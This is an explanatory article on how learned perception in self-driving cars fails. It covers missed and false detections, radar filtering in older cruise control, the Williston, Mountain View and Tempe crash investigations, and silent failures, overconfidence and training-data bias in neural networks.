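# How learned perception fails in self-driving cars: stopping, collision, and what each means for safety claims

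## What does perception do in a self-driving car, and what counts as a failure?

A self-driving car is a road vehicle in which software does some or all of the driving. Perception turns sensor measurements of the car's surroundings into a description of the road and everyone on it, which other software uses to steer, brake and accelerate. In current cars this is mostly learned perception, which means engineers train neural networks on large numbers of examples instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. The driving stack is all the software between the sensors and the steering, brakes and motor.

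Perception can fail without anything being broken. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) separates faults, such as a flipped memory bit or a deadlocked program, from functional insufficiencies, where every part runs as built and the result is still wrong. A camera system that cannot pick out a pedestrian in the rain has an insufficiency. ISO 26262 covers faults, and a separate standard, ISO 21448, covers insufficiencies. Companies that test automated cars in California must tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) about each disengagement, meaning each time a test car leaves automated mode. Fu and colleagues reviewed more than 2,500 of these reports from 2021 and attributed five times as many to insufficiencies as to faults.

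### A pedestrian steps out from behind a van

Suppose a car is driving at 40 km/h along a city street lined with parked vehicles. A pedestrian steps into the lane from behind a delivery van, 15 metres ahead.

Three kinds of sensor can register her. Cameras record colour and texture, so they alone can read a traffic light or a road sign, but they measure distance poorly and suffer in bad weather. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, producing a three-dimensional cloud of points. Waymo (2026), the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, pairs short-range lidar with its cameras for situations that require centimetre precision, such as an opening car door. Radar works in a similar way with radio waves. It measures distance and speed in darkness, rain and snow, but its picture is coarse, and according to Popular Science's *Why are ‘driverless’ cars still hitting things?*, it cannot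 tell an old tire from a living animal. For its current generation of cars, Waymo (2024) listed 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping views out to 500 metres. Tesla relies on cameras alone. Cameras and lidar are little help while the van blocks the view, however many the car has, so its time to react effectively starts when she emerges.

The first step is detection, in which the software picks an object out of the sensor data, estimates its position and size, and assigns it to a class, here "pedestrian". If a car has several kinds of sensor, sensor fusion combines their readings, for instance by matching lidar distances to the corresponding pixels of a camera image.

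Tracking then links detections from successive moments into one moving object with a direction and a speed. A long-established tool for this is the Kalman filter, which combines each new, noisy measurement with a forecast based on earlier ones.

Prediction estimates whether a pedestrian will walk on, stop, or turn back. Planning uses that estimate to choose the car's path and speed, and control turns the plan into brake pressure and steering angle. The car also has to determine its own position, a task called localisation, using maps, satellite positioning and its sensors.

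At 40 km/h the car covers about 11 metres a second, and under hard braking (8 metres per second squared, on a dry road) it needs a little under 8 metres to stop. That leaves just over 7 of the 15 metres, or about 0.65 seconds, for every step in the chain before the brakes take effect. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said "milliseconds really matter" when he used nearly the same scene, an object appearing from behind a parked car, to explain the company's design in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

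### Which steps are learned

In a modular stack, separate pieces of software handle perception, prediction, planning and control, and each passes its result to the next. Early versions used a good deal of hand-written code. A programmer would decide, for example, that the record for a vehicle should hold its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. A modular design lets an engineer inspect each piece on its own. But *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the connections between the pieces are brittle, because the planner never receives anything the perception module leaves out of its list of objects, even if it was plain in the original image.

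An end-to-end system replaces the chain with one trained network that maps sensor data to a planned path, or directly to steering and throttle. Tesla dropped its older modular code for such a design, and the British company Wayve built on one from the start. The term has become ambiguous, though. Guan and colleagues also apply it to systems that keep recognisable internal stages, provided that training tunes all the stages together for the final driving result. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo likewise describes "end-to-end" as a way of training, not a type of architecture.

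The line between perception and planning is blurred in Waymo's cars. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (Waymo, 2025) describes a fast network that combines camera, lidar and radar data to identify objects, and a slower vision-language model (a network trained on images and text) that interprets rare scenes such as a burning vehicle. A third network uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's path. During training, error signals pass backwards through all three networks. On the road, a separate layer checks each proposed path. Waymo (2026) still described the same fast-and-slow design in August.

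Detection, classification and prediction are now usually learned, and the choice of path increasingly is too. Conventional engineering remains mainly towards the end of the chain, in control and some of the safety checks. The most important question for anyone investigating a failure is whether the software still produces an explicit list of objects. An engineer can check whether a pedestrian was on that list, but if a single network produces no list, there may be no clear answer to whether the car "saw" her.

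### Driver assistance and driverless operation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the standard scale of automation, which runs from level 0, no automation, to level 5, a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which the software may steer, brake and maintain following distance, but a human must supervise at all times. From level 3 up, the system does all the driving, though at level 3 a person must still be ready to take over on request. Level 4 cars, such as Waymo's robotaxis, do not need anyone ready to take over as long as they stay within set conditions.

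A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions, such as roads, speeds, weather and times of day, for which it is designed or approved. A robotaxi service's domain might include certain city streets but exclude snow.

The same error has different consequences at level 2 and below than at level 3 and above. With driver assistance, a missed pedestrian leads to a collision only if the driver misses her too, and the driver can cancel an unnecessary stop by pressing the accelerator. Test drivers supervise prototypes in the same way. Fu and colleagues studied 32 road-test videos and found 71 scenes in which the system's perception or planning was wrong. In 62 of them, a collision or a hazardous situation could have followed if the driver had not stepped in or other road users had behaved differently. That figure is a judgement from watching videos, not a measured crash rate, but it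 gives an idea of how many errors an attentive driver can keep from ending in a crash.

A driverless car has no such person on board, so if it cannot or should not continue its trip, it is meant to reach a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines this as a stable, stopped state intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Some risk remains, and how much depends largely on where the car stops.

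The car can also call on a remote assistant, a person elsewhere who gives it information or advice, or sets it a new goal, when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant might confirm that a lane is closed, for example, but does not steer or brake. The California rules distinguish this role from that of a remote driver, who does so in real time from a distance.

### Five kinds of perception error

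Comparing the car's internal description with the actual street gives a short list of errors. Here they are for the pedestrian and the van.

| Error | What goes wrong | On the street with the van |
|---|---|---|
| Missed detection | Something real is absent from the description | The pedestrian is in the lane and the software registers nothing |
| Late detection | The object appears in the description too late to act on comfortably, or at all | The software registers her only when she is halfway across |
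| False detection | The description contains an obstacle that does not exist or does not matter | A shadow beside the van becomes a person |
| Misclassification | The object is there, with the wrong label | She becomes a post, so the prediction is that she will stay put |
| Misplacement | Position, orientation or size is wrong | The van comes out half a metre too wide |

A late detection is a missed detection that ends when the system finds the object, so there is no sharp line between the two. Losing an object for a single camera frame is usually harmless, but losing it for a second may not be. Developers can tune the system to miss fewer objects if they accept more false detections, or the reverse, but tuning cannot eliminate both kinds of error.

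All of these errors occur in practice. In 2024 a Tesla hit a deer standing in the road without braking, while running the company's driver-assistance software, Full Self-Driving, according to its owner. Sayan Mitra, an engineer at the University of Illinois, told Popular Science that the network may have had too few features to reliably detect a grey animal against grey pavement. Fu and colleagues deliberately produced other errors by running three driving stacks through identical simulated traffic. Baidu's Apollo, the most capable of them, detected a fast cyclist only after the bicycle had crossed the car's route, while a simpler stack, Autoware.Auto, had tracked it from the edge of the junction. Apollo also overestimated the size of a vehicle ahead, which Autoware.Auto measured correctly. A script drove the simulated car throughout, so neither error affected its motion, and the consequences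 have to be inferred.

### Four outcomes in motion

People on the street do not observe perception errors. They observe what the car does, and the harmful possibilities come down to four.

The car may brake for nothing. Phantom braking is sudden braking with no real hazard ahead, and a false detection is its obvious cause.

Immobilisation means that a driverless car stops in the road and does not move on by itself. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules, defines it more narrowly as a stop in an active traffic lane after which a human driver, at the scene or remote, has to take over. Companies will have to report such events, along with hard braking, under the regulations announced in April in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

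Hazardous motion includes failing to stop and hitting something the car should have avoided. It also includes wrong moves, such as pulling out when the car should have yielded, swerving into an occupied lane, or turning into a closed road.

Pairing false detections with needless stops and missed detections with collisions is accurate often enough to be useful, but the planner and the surrounding traffic can lead to a different outcome.

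In the late-detection case, the software registers the pedestrian one second after she steps out. If the planner has kept the car at 40 km/h, the car covers 11 of the 15 metres between them in that second and hits her at about 28 km/h, even with full braking. A planner that treats a parked van as a place where people may appear will already have slowed to 25 km/h, and with the same one-second delay its car stops about 5 metres short of her. A report on the collision would probably blame perception, but the same error would go unreported in the second case because the car hit no one.

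If perception overestimates the van's width by half a metre, the same error can immobilise the car or put it in hazardous motion, depending on the traffic and the planner. On a narrow street with a steady stream of oncoming cars, the gap looks too small and the car waits behind the van indefinitely. If the oncoming lane is quiet but not empty, a planner that accepts more risk steers the car further across the centre line than necessary, and it may meet an oncoming vehicle.

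### Errors of seeing and errors of deciding

Many incidents that people attribute to a car not seeing something are at least partly decision errors. Fu and colleagues describe a test car turning right at a T-junction while a pedestrian walks towards the crossing. The cameras pick up the pedestrian and the software tracks the person correctly, but it fails to predict that the pedestrian will cross, so the car does not slow down and the human driver takes over. To a passenger, this would look the same as a missed detection.

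In the same simulations, Apollo also made the reverse mistake. It perceived an oncoming truck and wrongly predicted that the truck would cross the car's path, which can trigger emergency braking. The error was in prediction, though a bystander would call the result phantom braking and suspect a false detection.

Sometimes perception and prediction both work correctly and the choice is still hard. In Mitra's example, a small foam cooler falls off a truck on a busy highway while another driver is tailgating the automated car. Braking hard would avoid the cooler but risk a rear-end crash.

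In *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Khan, LeMaster and Najm (2024) sorted California's disengagement reports for 2022 and 2023 by cause. Perception in the strict sense accounted for about 17 percent of disengagements, compared with about 24 percent for prediction, 21 for planning, 17 for hardware, software and other system problems, 11 for control and 9 for localisation.

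The figures are rough. Apple alone filed 73 percent of the reports in 2022 and 49 percent in 2023, and companies describe causes in their own words. The share attributed to planning fell from 30 to 9 percent between the two years. Test drivers started most of the disengagements, some purely out of caution, so the reported causes are not causes of crashes.

The share of failures attributed to perception also depends on how broadly perception is defined. Fu and colleagues count wrong predictions and localisation errors, along with missed and false objects, as flaws in the car's model of the world. Such flaws made up half of the insufficiencies in the 2021 reports. The corresponding categories from Khan and colleagues add up to about 50 percent of the disengagements in 2022 and 2023. A company or a critic can therefore attribute either one-sixth or one-half of the same record to perception failure,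 depending on whether they include errors such as tracking a pedestrian perfectly but mispredicting what the pedestrian will do.

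## How did rule-based and older autopilot systems fail?

From the 2000s to about 2018, before neural networks handled most perception, carmakers sold cars that could brake and follow traffic on their own. Engineers understood these systems' main weakness and carmakers described it in owner's manuals, but people still died because of it. Crashes from that period don't show how often a 2026 car fails.

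### Why cruise control drove at stopped cars

Adaptive cruise control holds a speed that the driver sets and slows down behind a slower vehicle. Early versions relied on radar.

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres a second. If its radar detects an object closing at 5 metres a second, the object must be moving at 25 metres a second in the same direction, so it is traffic. If the object is closing at 30 metres a second, the car's own speed, it is standing still. It could be a broken-down car in the lane, but it could also be a road sign, a guardrail or a bridge, since these close at the same speed.

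Direction would help tell them apart, but early radars measured it poorly. At 100 metres, a one-degree error shifts an object's apparent position sideways by 1.7 metres, or about half a lane. An overhead sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips, also often appears to be on a collision course with the car, according to a Tesla post reprinted in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016). Maps and satellite positioning were too imprecise to show whether the car would pass underneath, and by the time the slope changed it was too late to brake. Metal objects could also look bigger than they were. Fortune (2016) reports Tesla's example of a soda can, whose concave bottom can look like a large and dangerous object.

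At a highway speed of 30 metres a second, a car needs about 56 metres to stop under hard braking, so it had to start braking at least that far from an obstacle. At that distance, the radar often could not show which stationary object was in the way. If the car had braked for all of them, it would have braked for bridges and signs on every trip. Engineers therefore wrote rules that discarded echoes from objects the radar had never tracked in motion. The rules kept echoes from vehicles that the radar had tracked moving before they stopped, so the same cruise control could follow a queue of traffic to a standstill.

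Anyone could reproduce the resulting failure. Volvo Cars' *Changing target with Adaptive Cruise Control* describes what happens when a car is following another at more than about 30 km/h and the leading vehicle moves aside to reveal a stationary one. The cruise control "will ignore the stationary vehicle and instead accelerate to the stored speed", and the driver has to brake. Volvo Cars' *Radar sensor* lists people, animals, bicycles and oncoming vehicles as other things the system does not brake for. Polestar's *Change of target with cruise control functions*, in a 2023 manual, still warned about stationary vehicles.

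Filtering did not get rid of false braking either. A 2009 Cadillac manual on ManualsOnline warns that the cruise control may not react to stationary or slow-moving vehicles. The manual also says the car might brake for signs and guardrails in a curve, and calls this "normal operation". It was an early form of the phantom braking that later drivers complained about.

### A trained classifier among the rules

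Automatic emergency braking is a separate function that applies the brakes at the last moment if the driver does not. It had to brake for at least some stopped cars, so several manufacturers added a camera to confirm what the radar detected.

In Tesla's 2015 cars, radar and camera both had to detect a target before the car would brake, according to *ODI Resume* (2017), the closing report of an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The camera fed a chip, supplied by Mobileye, that classified targets using a large dataset of images of the rear ends of vehicles.

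The difference between older cars, often described as running on rules, and newer ones, described as running on learning, is one of degree. The 2015 Tesla already contained a trained vision classifier, and engineers wrote the rules around it, such as which sensor had to confirm which and when the car should hold off braking. In newer cars, training shapes much more of the system.

### Williston, 2016

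On 7 May 2016, a driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance package, in a Model S near Williston, Florida, when a truck turned left across the highway in front of the car. The car drove under the truck's semitrailer at 119 km/h. The impact sheared off the car's roof and killed the driver.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash and reported in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) that the two drivers could have had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. The car's data contained no record of the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object. The car gave no warning and did not brake.

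According to NHTSA, the camera's classifier had learned from the backs of vehicles, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target. NHTSA also explains that the radar system looked for vehicles moving in the same direction as the Tesla. A truck crossing at a right angle has almost no speed in that direction, so to a radar it resembles a bridge. Autopilot could also brake for an object that the camera detected but could not classify, but the NTSB notes that this required the radar to detect the object too.

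None of the dozen other manufacturers NHTSA asked had designed its emergency braking for crossing traffic either. *A Test Track Evaluation of Tesla Model S and Mercedes C300* (NHTSA, 2017) reports that both cars avoided most rear-end collisions, including some with a stopped vehicle, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle that crossed its path. In crossing tests from a 2011 research project for NHTSA, the system being tested usually recognised the target very late or not at all. The researchers doubted that carmakers would soon offer braking for such crashes, partly because it might increase false activations.

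Tesla told NHTSA that it had validated emergency braking for front-to-rear collisions, the use it was designed for. NHTSA closed the case without finding a defect or any incident in which the systems had not performed as designed. In ISO terms, this was an insufficiency, not a fault.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield and the Tesla driver's inattention. It added that Autopilot's design had let him stop paying attention for long periods. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, and the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds.

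Four months after the crash, Tesla's *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016) announced that radar, until then a supplement to the camera, could now act as a primary sensor without visual confirmation. Tesla's cars would record stationary objects, such as bridges and signs, that drivers passed safely, so that the company could build a list of harmless ones. In Tech.co's *Elon Musk on Tesla's Autopilot 8.0*, Musk says Tesla had not relied on radar earlier because it was not confident it could "resolve false positives". He also said he believed the update would have saved the Williston driver. The update did not end this type of crash. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer* describes how another Tesla on Autopilot struck a crossing semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, on 1 March 2019, killing the Tesla's driver.

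### Mountain View, 2018

On 23 March 2018, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot was following another car along Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, where an exit lane splits off to the left. A paved triangle, called a gore, separates the exit lane from the through lanes and ends at a concrete barrier with a crash cushion in front of it.

According to the NTSB's analysis of the car's data, Autopilot steered left towards the gore about 5.9 seconds before impact, 170 metres from the cushion. Two seconds later the car was fully inside the gore and no longer detected a vehicle ahead, so the cruise control began to accelerate from 100 km/h towards the 121 km/h the driver had set. The car hit the cushion at 114 km/h without braking or giving a collision warning. The driver died in hospital.

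The NTSB attributed the steering error that put the car in the gore to limitations in the lane-keeping vision software. The car accelerated because it followed a simple rule, as designed, to return to the set speed when no vehicle is ahead, and this made the crash worse. The 2009 Cadillac manual had already warned that cruise control could lose track of the vehicle ahead near an exit ramp and speed up.

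It is less clear why the radar did not trigger the brakes. A Hackaday commentary from that year argued that the radar should have registered the barrier, and that Tesla probably gave radar data little weight because so much of it came from harmless stationary objects. This explanation is an inference, though it fits Tesla's own account of the problem. The NTSB made a narrower finding, that Tesla had not designed the collision-avoidance systems to detect a crash cushion and that they did not detect it.

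The driver did not brake or steer away, probably because a game on his phone had distracted him. The cushion had been unusable since another crash 11 days earlier, and the NTSB concluded that he would most likely have survived if the state had repaired it in time.

### Tempe, 2018

Five days before the Mountain View crash, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The car was a Volvo XC90 with lidar, radar, cameras and Uber's own experimental driving system, and a human operator was behind the wheel. Its software classified objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicycles or "other". By then, companies largely used trained networks for this kind of task.

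The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | First detection, by radar; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary, not on the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
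| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or other, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plan to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, with braking on hold |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; alarm and plan for a gradual slowdown |
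| 0.02 | (none) | Operator takes the wheel, at 63 km/h |

The car detected Herzberg when she was more than 100 metres away and tracked her until the crash, but the label it gave her kept changing and was never "pedestrian". The wrong label need not have been fatal, because avoiding her required recognising that she was moving sideways into the car's lane, not identifying what she was.

Whenever an object's label changed, a rule made the software stop using the object's earlier positions to predict its path and start again from an assumption based on the new label. The software treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. It assumed by default that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, which was wrong for a woman walking a bicycle across it.

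The software had no preset goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict a crossing from their measured speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB's remark, quoted in Fortune (2019), that the design did not include "a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians" is therefore slightly too strong.

With a correct prediction, the car could have stopped in time, even though Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was still about 46 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, but the software predicted that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

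By 1.2 seconds before impact, about 22 metres were left. The software now treated the situation as an emergency, so a rule held back the brakes for one second so that the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. The software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, another rule allowed maximum braking only if it would prevent the collision altogether. Braking could not prevent it, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was already slowing a little, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

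According to the final report, Uber's system delayed emergency braking and then applied an all-or-nothing test. Hackaday, writing before that report, had said more broadly that Uber had turned emergency braking off. The test was a mistake even if the only aim was to avoid a collision, because slowing down gives a pedestrian time to get clear. Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which was inactive whenever Uber's system was driving, had no such restriction. Volvo simulated it with 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. In 17 of them the car slowed enough for her to pass, and in the other three it hit her at less than 16 km/h. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse.

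The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. She looked down about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as permitted even when a collision was unavoidable. According to Fortune, the company told investigators that the new version would have begun braking more than four seconds before impact.

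### What readable rules made easier

Once investigators had the data from the Tempe crash, they could identify the rules that had failed, and Uber could rewrite them. Engineers could also predict some failures before any crash. If the software discards radar echoes from stationary objects, the car will eventually drive toward a stopped vehicle, and a carmaker can warn of this in the manual or reproduce it on a test track.

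*Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) makes a more formal version of this case. Neural networks usually detect and classify objects in a single step, so a classification error can cause the car to miss an obstacle. A conventional algorithm that groups lidar points into solid objects does not need to classify them. Engineers can analyse it and state the conditions under which it will detect an obstacle, though the guarantee holds only within those conditions. For a network, they can offer only statistical evidence. The paper tested such an algorithm alongside Baidu's Apollo in a simulator, and it protected the car when Apollo's detector missed an obstacle.

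Some predictable failures still happened. In 2015, NHTSA decided to recommend cars whose emergency braking met fixed criteria for rear-end crashes. The Model X met them, but the tests used only motor vehicles as targets and went no faster than 72 km/h. The Model X that crashed in Mountain View hit a crash cushion at 114 km/h. The NTSB later asked NHTSA to add crossing vehicles and roadside hardware to the tests.

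Manuals did not help much either. The Model X manual contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations, and the Williston driver used the system on roads that his manual advised against. Documenting a weakness protects people only if the driver knows about it and is watching the road. The NTSB's *Partial Automation Investigations* lists two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which cars with partial automation ran into stopped vehicles. Carmakers had been warning drivers about that situation for at least 15 years, though the technical cause may have been different by 2024.

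The effects of rules were also harder to predict in combination. Uber's software dropped an object's history when its label changed, waited a second to rule out a false alarm, and limited how hard the car could brake. An engineer could have defended each rule separately, but together they left almost no time to react to a person whose label kept changing. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times before the crash.

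## How do neural-network driving systems fail differently?

After the Tempe crash, investigators could identify the rule that discarded Herzberg's earlier positions and the rule that held back the brakes. A neural network instead consists of millions of numerical weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples, and engineers cannot tell from the weights which objects the network will miss. When it misses one, the car often does not detect the error.

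### No alarm when nothing is detected

If a detector misses a pedestrian, it outputs a list of objects without her on it, just as it would if the lane were empty, so the planner maintains the car's speed. Engineers call this a silent failure because every component is working and none reports a problem. By contrast, a broken camera cable stops the flow of images, which simple software can detect.

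The detector attaches a confidence score to each object it finds, so low scores might serve as a warning. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested this idea by running CenterPoint, a lidar detector, on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of recorded city driving. In 15 percent of the frames, CenterPoint missed at least one road user in a strip reaching 50 metres ahead and 5.5 metres to either side.

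The highest confidence score in a frame was worse than chance at flagging missed objects. Given one frame with a miss and one without, a monitor that used this score identified the frame with the miss only 44 percent of the time. This is probably because crowded streets contain more objects to miss and also more objects that are easy to detect, and the easy ones raise the highest score.

Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor that follows the network's intermediate values over several frames, and it was right 70 percent of the time. But to catch 95 percent of the frames with a miss, it would also raise false alarms in 76 percent of the frames without a miss. A car that slowed down at every alarm would slow down most of the time. The 15 percent figure somewhat overstates the danger because it includes road users who were not in the car's way and objects that the detector found but placed more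 than 3 metres off.

*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports much better results for a monitor that caught 29 of 31 silent failures in 100 difficult scenarios and gave no false alarms in 100 ordinary ones. It was tested on those 200 chosen scenarios rather than on thousands of frames of recorded traffic, so the difference in results may be due as much to the tests as to the monitors. Monitors that look only inside the detector can also miss failures, because the detector's internal features can look normal even while it is missing a person. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) tries to overcome this limit with a second, general-purpose network.

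### High confidence on unfamiliar input

Suppose a network has to label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian or a bicycle. It computes a raw number for each class. In a common design, a function called softmax then turns these numbers into shares that add up to one. It raises *e* to each number and divides each result by the sum of the results for all classes. With raw numbers of 6, 1 and 0, "vehicle" gets 99 percent.

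A neural network may classify a trailer lying on its side as a vehicle with 99 percent confidence, even if no training example showed a trailer from below. This can happen because the trailer's wheels and sheet metal produce values similar to those from an upright one. The 99 percent means only that the object resembles a vehicle more than a pedestrian or a bicycle. It doesn't measure how little the object resembles anything in the training data. The software may then predict that the overturned trailer will keep driving.

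Some detectors score each class separately, so they don't have to assign every object to a class. An unfamiliar object can then get a low score in every class, and the software drops it from its list of detected objects without warning, rather than mislabeling it with high confidence.

In March 2023, a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. Missy Cummings, an engineering researcher and former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, describes the crash in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum essay *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. Cruise attributed it to a model that had estimated where the rear of the bus would be from the dimensions of a normal bus. The lidar had detected the bus correctly, but the model rejected the lidar data.

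### Small changes in light, and errors that last

A detector usually reports an object when its score passes a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian in a grey coat scores 0.55. The sun drops a little, and the light changes so slightly that a passenger would hardly notice. The coat now contrasts less with the road, the score falls to 0.45, and the detector stops reporting her. A change of viewpoint can also push a score below the threshold, for example when a stopped car stands diagonally across the lane and the network was trained mostly on cars seen straight from behind.

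The old radar filters also had thresholds, but those applied to closing speed, which an engineer could calculate in advance. Nobody can list all the combinations of light, angle and clothing that push a learned score below its threshold. Cummings notes that the time of day alone can change how a self-driving car handles a given road, and suggests the sun's angle as a possible reason.

Tracking would cover such a miss if it lasted for a single frame, but a network that fails on one frame is likely to fail on the next, because successive frames show nearly the same scene in the same light. If a detector missed a pedestrian in one frame out of ten at random, the chance of missing her in 12 frames in a row would be one in a trillion. But in one test in *Taming Silent Failures*, a detector missed a pedestrian for 12 consecutive frames during glare, although the pedestrian was clearly visible before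 and after. At an assumed ten frames a second, that is 1.2 seconds. A car at 40 km/h covers 13 metres in that time, most of the distance to the pedestrian who stepped out from behind the van.

Yatbaz and colleagues found a hint of the same persistence. Their monitor predicted misses 1.5 seconds ahead almost as well as it detected current ones, and they suggest that lasting errors may be part of the reason.

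### The same network in every car

Two cars with the same network, sensors and view will make the same mistake, whereas two human drivers at a confusing junction will often make different mistakes, or only one of them will make any. If a city installs a new type of barrier that the network classifies as open road, every car in the fleet is likely to make that error from the first day. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one cause makes many units fail together. Crashes in a fleet are therefore not statistically independent. A correction can also reach every car through one update.

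A programmer who changes a rule can see which lines have changed, even if the consequences are hard to foresee, as they were at Uber. But if the company retrains the network on pictures of the barrier, it changes weights that the network also uses for everything else. The new version may recognise the barrier but detect a dark motorcycle a little later than the old one did. Software engineers call this kind of loss a regression. Tesla often uses the word in internal documents about how its system performs in poor visibility. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked the company to define it.

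*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how specific these weaknesses are. For each of two end-to-end research models, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, the researchers ran an automated search for manoeuvres by another vehicle that would make that model crash, and kept 50 in which a safe escape existed. They then retrained both models on video of such scenes, mixed with ordinary driving so that the models would not lose what they had already learned, and normal driving remained largely intact.

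Scenes aimed at DiffusionDrive lowered its collision rate by 18.3 percentage points, but scenes aimed at SparseDrive lowered DiffusionDrive's rate by only 6.7 points. Two versions of one company's network are presumably more alike than these two models, but the company still cannot assume that tests that exposed the old version's weaknesses will expose the new version's.

Leaving a network unchanged doesn't solve the problem either. It becomes less accurate as new kinds of scooters, buses and construction zones appear on the streets, which Cummings calls model drift.

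### Why the training data contain so few crashes

Driving networks learn mostly from recordings of ordinary driving. Seyam and colleagues cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03 percent of driving time, or about one second per hour. Companies cannot stage many of these interactions on public roads.

Recording more of the same would not fully solve this. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (University of Wisconsin–Madison, November 2026) points out that even the dangerous moments in these recordings nearly always end well, because the drivers braked or swerved in time. A network trained on them learns what happens after a car cuts in almost entirely from cases in which nobody crashed. This is survivorship bias, the error of drawing conclusions from survivors alone.

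The researchers measured the effect in world models, which are networks that generate video of how a traffic scene will continue. A car could use one to compare possible manoeuvres before choosing. For each of 100 dashcam recordings of real accidents, they gave each model one frame and the path the recording car took, but no information about how anyone else would move. They then watched the generated videos for collisions.

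Two existing models, Vista and GEM, generated a collision in 9 and 12 of the 100 scenes, respectively, when started half a second before the real impact. In the other scenes, the car in the generated video most often slowed down or left the path the researchers had specified. Sometimes the vehicle ahead kept pace, so the gap never closed, and in one video a van vanished.

The researchers then trained their own model on about 7,700 clips of routine driving and 7,900 clips from accident videos, of which 6,194 showed a crash. They also gave extra weight to the parts of the picture occupied by other road users. This model generated a collision in 86 of the 100 scenes. But it also falsely generated a crash in 8 percent of 50 uneventful clips from the accident collection, compared with 2 percent for each of the older models. On 100 clips from nuScenes, no model generated a crash in more than 1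 percent.

To test whether using Vista or the new model would change a driving decision, researchers drove a van towards a pedestrian dummy on a cart six times, with a human at the wheel. At ten recorded moments in each run, the software had to choose between driving on and braking. Once the dummy had started to cross, the software chose to brake 30 percent of the time when using Vista and every time when using the new model. Before the crossing, the software using Vista correctly chose to drive on every time, while the software using the new model braked unnecessarily at three of 30 moments, each just before the dummy moved.

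The comparison favours the new model somewhat, because its training clips came from the same collection as the 100 accidents, though not from the same recordings. Its low rate of false collisions on uneventful clips from that collection suggests that it had not merely learned to associate dashcam footage with crashes. It is less certain how far the result applies to commercial cars, because Vista and GEM are research models, and a company with a large fleet has recordings of its own crashes to train on. Waymo and Tesla have not said publicly how much they use such recordings.

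### What engineers can inspect and overrule

How easy it is to find an error depends on the design of the driving stack. The middle column below describes systems such as UniAD, an end-to-end research model that still outputs a list of objects and their predicted motion.

| | Modular stack with learned parts | End-to-end with internal stages | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers can inspect | The output of every module | Objects and forecasts, though the path may not follow from them | Sensor data and the final path |
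| What a rule can overrule | Objects, forecasts or the path | The path, checked against the detected objects | The path, if the rule has its own source of obstacles |
| Where an error first shows | In the module that made it | In the objects, in the forecasts or only in the path | In the path |

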